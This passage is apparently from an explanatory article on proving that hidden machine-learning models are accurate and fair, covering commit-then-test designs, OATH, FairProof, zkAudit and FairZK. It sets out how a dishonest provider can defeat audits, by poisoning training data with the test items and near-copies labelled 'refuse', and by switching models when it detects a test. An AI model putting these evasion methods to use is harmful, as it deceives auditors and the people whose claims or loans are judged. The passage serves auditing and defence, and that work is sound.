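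A malicious provider that knows the test examples can do much worse. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that wants to refuse claims but has to pass an accuracy test. The insurer puts the test claims into the training data with the right answers, then adds slightly altered copies of each one with the answer "refuse". If the test includes a valid claim for $4,000, the training data might also include claims for $3,999 and $4,001 marked "refuse". A decision tree, which classifies each case by asking a series of questions about it, can learn all of these examples if it grows large enough. It then approves the valid test claims and refuses nearly everything else.

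The team tried versions of this on six public datasets, mostly with test sets of 1,000 records. In one case, the model was over 99% accurate on the test set and less than 30% accurate on new records from the same source. In the fairness version, the gap between men and women was close to 0 on the test set and close to 100 points on new records. That version gave the test records random answers, so an accuracy test would have caught it. The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

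Comparing the training data with the test data may not help. The attacker can add copies of the test records until a standard statistical test finds no difference between the two sets.

A proof of training doesn't stop the attack either, because the provider trains correctly on the bad data. The proof would help if it covered data that the client had committed to, as with the hospital's letters. But a contractor that collects the data itself, or adds its own, could still carry out the attack.

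### Commit first, then test

As in zkLLMPoT, the remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the client chooses the test examples. Luck and colleagues proved that this works for any property that the client can estimate from a sample. For accuracy, suppose the client draws $n$ fresh examples and allows a margin of $\delta$ above the agreed error rate. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most

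$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

If the contract allows 10% errors, the client could test the model on 10,000 examples and accept it if it gets at most 12% wrong. A model with a true error rate above 14% would then pass less than once in 1,000 attempts, and a model that met the contract would be rejected just as rarely. This test is practical for loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, but doctors would need about 500 hours to label 10,000 letters.

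The same team reviewed nine published schemes for proving that a hidden model is accurate, fair or private, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed, and the other three are vulnerable if the checker uses public test data, as their designers suggest. In one of the worst cases, a fairness check called P2NIA, the provider supplies both the test records and the model's answers, so it can make the answers up.

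In one of the sound designs, by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model, the client commits to its test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

The client can use each test set only once, because the provider sees the examples during the test and could train the next version of the model on them. A hospital gets new patients every day, so it can keep making new tests, but a client with a fixed archive will eventually run out of unused examples.

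### When the provider hosts the model

A provider that keeps the model can also answer a test with one model and real requests with another, which *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls model switching. The provider only needs to recognise the test, which is easy if it comes from a regulator's account, arrives as one large batch or uses a public dataset. *OATH* doesn't report an experiment on how well a provider could recognise a test.

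The hospital sends every request and sees every answer, so it can let the service write letters as usual, then pick 769 patients from each group and have doctors read their letters. Because the hospital picks the patients after the letters are written, the provider can't treat the checked letters differently from the rest.

An outsider can't test a model this way. For example, a regulator that wants to check a bank's loan model can't see the applications, and the bank may refuse to hand over the model. Researchers have designed cryptographic fairness checks mainly for cases like this. A client that has the weights, or can see all of the model's answers, can test the model itself without these checks.

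### What the cryptographic checks prove

*Confidential-PROFITT* covers the training of decision trees. A question such as "Do you work part-time?" can reveal a lot about whether an applicant is a woman, even if the tree never asks about sex. *Confidential-PROFITT* limits how much each question may reveal about whether someone belongs to a protected group, which made the trees fairer in tests on four datasets. The provider then proves that its tree respects the limit, without showing the tree or the data. But according to Luck and colleagues' review, the method assumes that the provider commits to its real training data. A dishonest provider could choose records on which an unfair tree looks fair. A follow-up, *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees*, lets anyone check the proof without exchanging messages with the provider.

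*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) checks fairness for individuals by giving each applicant a certificate. The certificate shows how far their other details could change, in combination with any change of sex or other protected attribute, before the decision would change. Suppose a model approves men who earn over $30,000 and women who earn over $33,000. A man who earns $38,000 gets a certificate of $5,000, because a woman with the same income would lose the loan if her income fell by that much. A man who earns $31,000 gets zero, because a woman with the same income would be refused.

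To find this distance, the provider divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a linear formula. It searches outwards from the applicant, region by region, until it reaches the nearest point where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest distance. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Yadav and colleagues tested only tiny networks and say the method may not be feasible for very large ones.

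A small certificate doesn't always mean that the model discriminates. If the limit is $30,000 for everyone, a person who earns $30,500 would get a certificate of only $500. A large certificate doesn't rule out a gap between groups, since a model could penalise part-time work without using sex.

OATH checks the group fairness gap across a hosted model's real decisions:

1. The provider commits to its model and proves that the gap on a trial dataset is below the agreed limit.
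2. Each applicant gets an answer from the model and sends the auditor a hash of the application and the answer.
3. Later, the provider commits to all the applications and answers and proves that the gap across them is below the limit.
4. The auditor picks 3,800 decisions at random from each group. The provider proves that the committed model made them and that they match the applicants' hashes.

To change the measured gap by one percentage point, the provider would have to falsify at least half a per cent of one group's records. The provider would then escape detection with probability at most $(1 - 0.005)^{3800}$, or about five in a billion. For a change of a quarter of a point, the probability is at most about 0.9%. The auditor has to check the same number of decisions whether the model made 100,000 or ten million.

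The applicant waits about a quarter of a second, because the slow proofs come later. Franzese and colleagues estimated about 115 days of computing in total for a network with 42.5 million weights that made a million decisions. Proving every decision would take about 17 years.

Newer software may be much faster. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt part of OATH with their own proof system, proving 7,600 decisions by a small three-layer network took less than six seconds on a laptop. That time excludes the comparison with the applicants' hashes, which took most of the time in OATH's original tests. They also proved a network's decisions on all 45,000 people in a dataset in 40 seconds. The commit-then-test method therefore already looks practical for small models.

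zkAudit is the most general of these systems. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, have the provider commit to the training data and final weights and prove that training on the data produced the weights. Anyone can then propose a calculation on the data and weights, and the provider returns the answer with a proof. A bank's regulator could ask for the approval rate in each group, and a publisher could ask whether its books were in the training data. The system reveals the model's architecture and gives no protection against poisoned data.

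In FairZK, the provider proves a score calculated from the model's weights and from general statistics about the population, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes. This avoids running the model on test records, so FairZK can handle much larger networks. The score is in principle an upper limit on the gap, but the neural networks' scores ranged from about 10 to 2,022, and a gap can't exceed 1. The score is therefore useful only for rough comparisons between similar models. On the income data, networks with gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points scored 57.0 and 54.8.

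| System | What the provider proves | Models | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | A fair training rule held on the data it chose | Decision trees and groups of trees | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | How robust one person's decision is | Networks with about 130 weights or fewer | 1.2 minutes per decision on German loan data; about 4 on income data |
| OATH | The gap across real decisions | Logistic regression and a network with 130 weights; larger ones estimated | About 83 minutes per audit for logistic regression |
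| zkAudit | Any agreed calculation on the data and weights | Image classifiers and a small recommender | From $108 and $10 |
| FairZK | A score loosely related to the gap | Up to 47 million weights | Under 6 minutes |

### Language models

There seems to be no published cryptographic proof that a language model is fair. The hospital could adapt zkLLMPoT, which proves a model's score on test texts, and ask for separate scores for each group of patients. Liang and colleagues estimated that a proof would take 131 seconds per text for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proofs for 1,538 letters would take a little over two days, which is practical for an occasional audit. But the score would measure how well the model predicts the hospital's existing letters, including any bias in them.

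*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. It proposes using secure hardware instead, which would produce an attestation identifying the model and the test conditions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for checks on demand, proofs of only a sample when requests arrive constantly, and secure hardware when the people relying on the audit are willing to trust it. A provider could forge the attestation with an interposer, a device that intercepts traffic between the processor and memory, so a client that fears a malicious provider would still have reason to require a zero-knowledge proof despite the extra computation.

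Neither method can determine whether a letter is good. Someone has to read it or write a program to score it, and the proof can only confirm that the scoring happened as agreed.

### Missing group labels and changing users

All the group tests require data on who belongs to which group. OATH assumes that every application states the protected attribute and that applicants tell the truth. But many clients don't record ethnicity or disability, and some aren't allowed to. A model trained without the protected attribute can still be unfair, because other details, such as a postcode, can stand in for it.

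A client could guess people's groups from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses tend to make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the client puts a random 10% of each into the wrong group. It would measure rates of 58% and 42%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. To correct for this, the client needs to estimate how often its guesses are wrong, perhaps by asking a small sample of people which group they belong to.

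Checking equalised odds also requires the true outcomes, which the client may never learn. A bank can see whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. To find out, it could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it might lose money on them.

Even a perfect test applies only to people like those tested. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the OATH paper, Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that a certificate based on a fixed dataset can't guarantee fairness once the users change, and that auditors should check real decisions instead. Luck co-wrote that version, so the 2026 review's favourable rating of OATH isn't fully independent, but the argument also applies to the hospital. If the hospital opens a clinic where a fifth of patients need an interpreter, a result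 based on 200 such patients from its old clinics may not hold there. It would have to draw a new sample from that clinic's letters, and would soon have enough patients to measure the gap properly.
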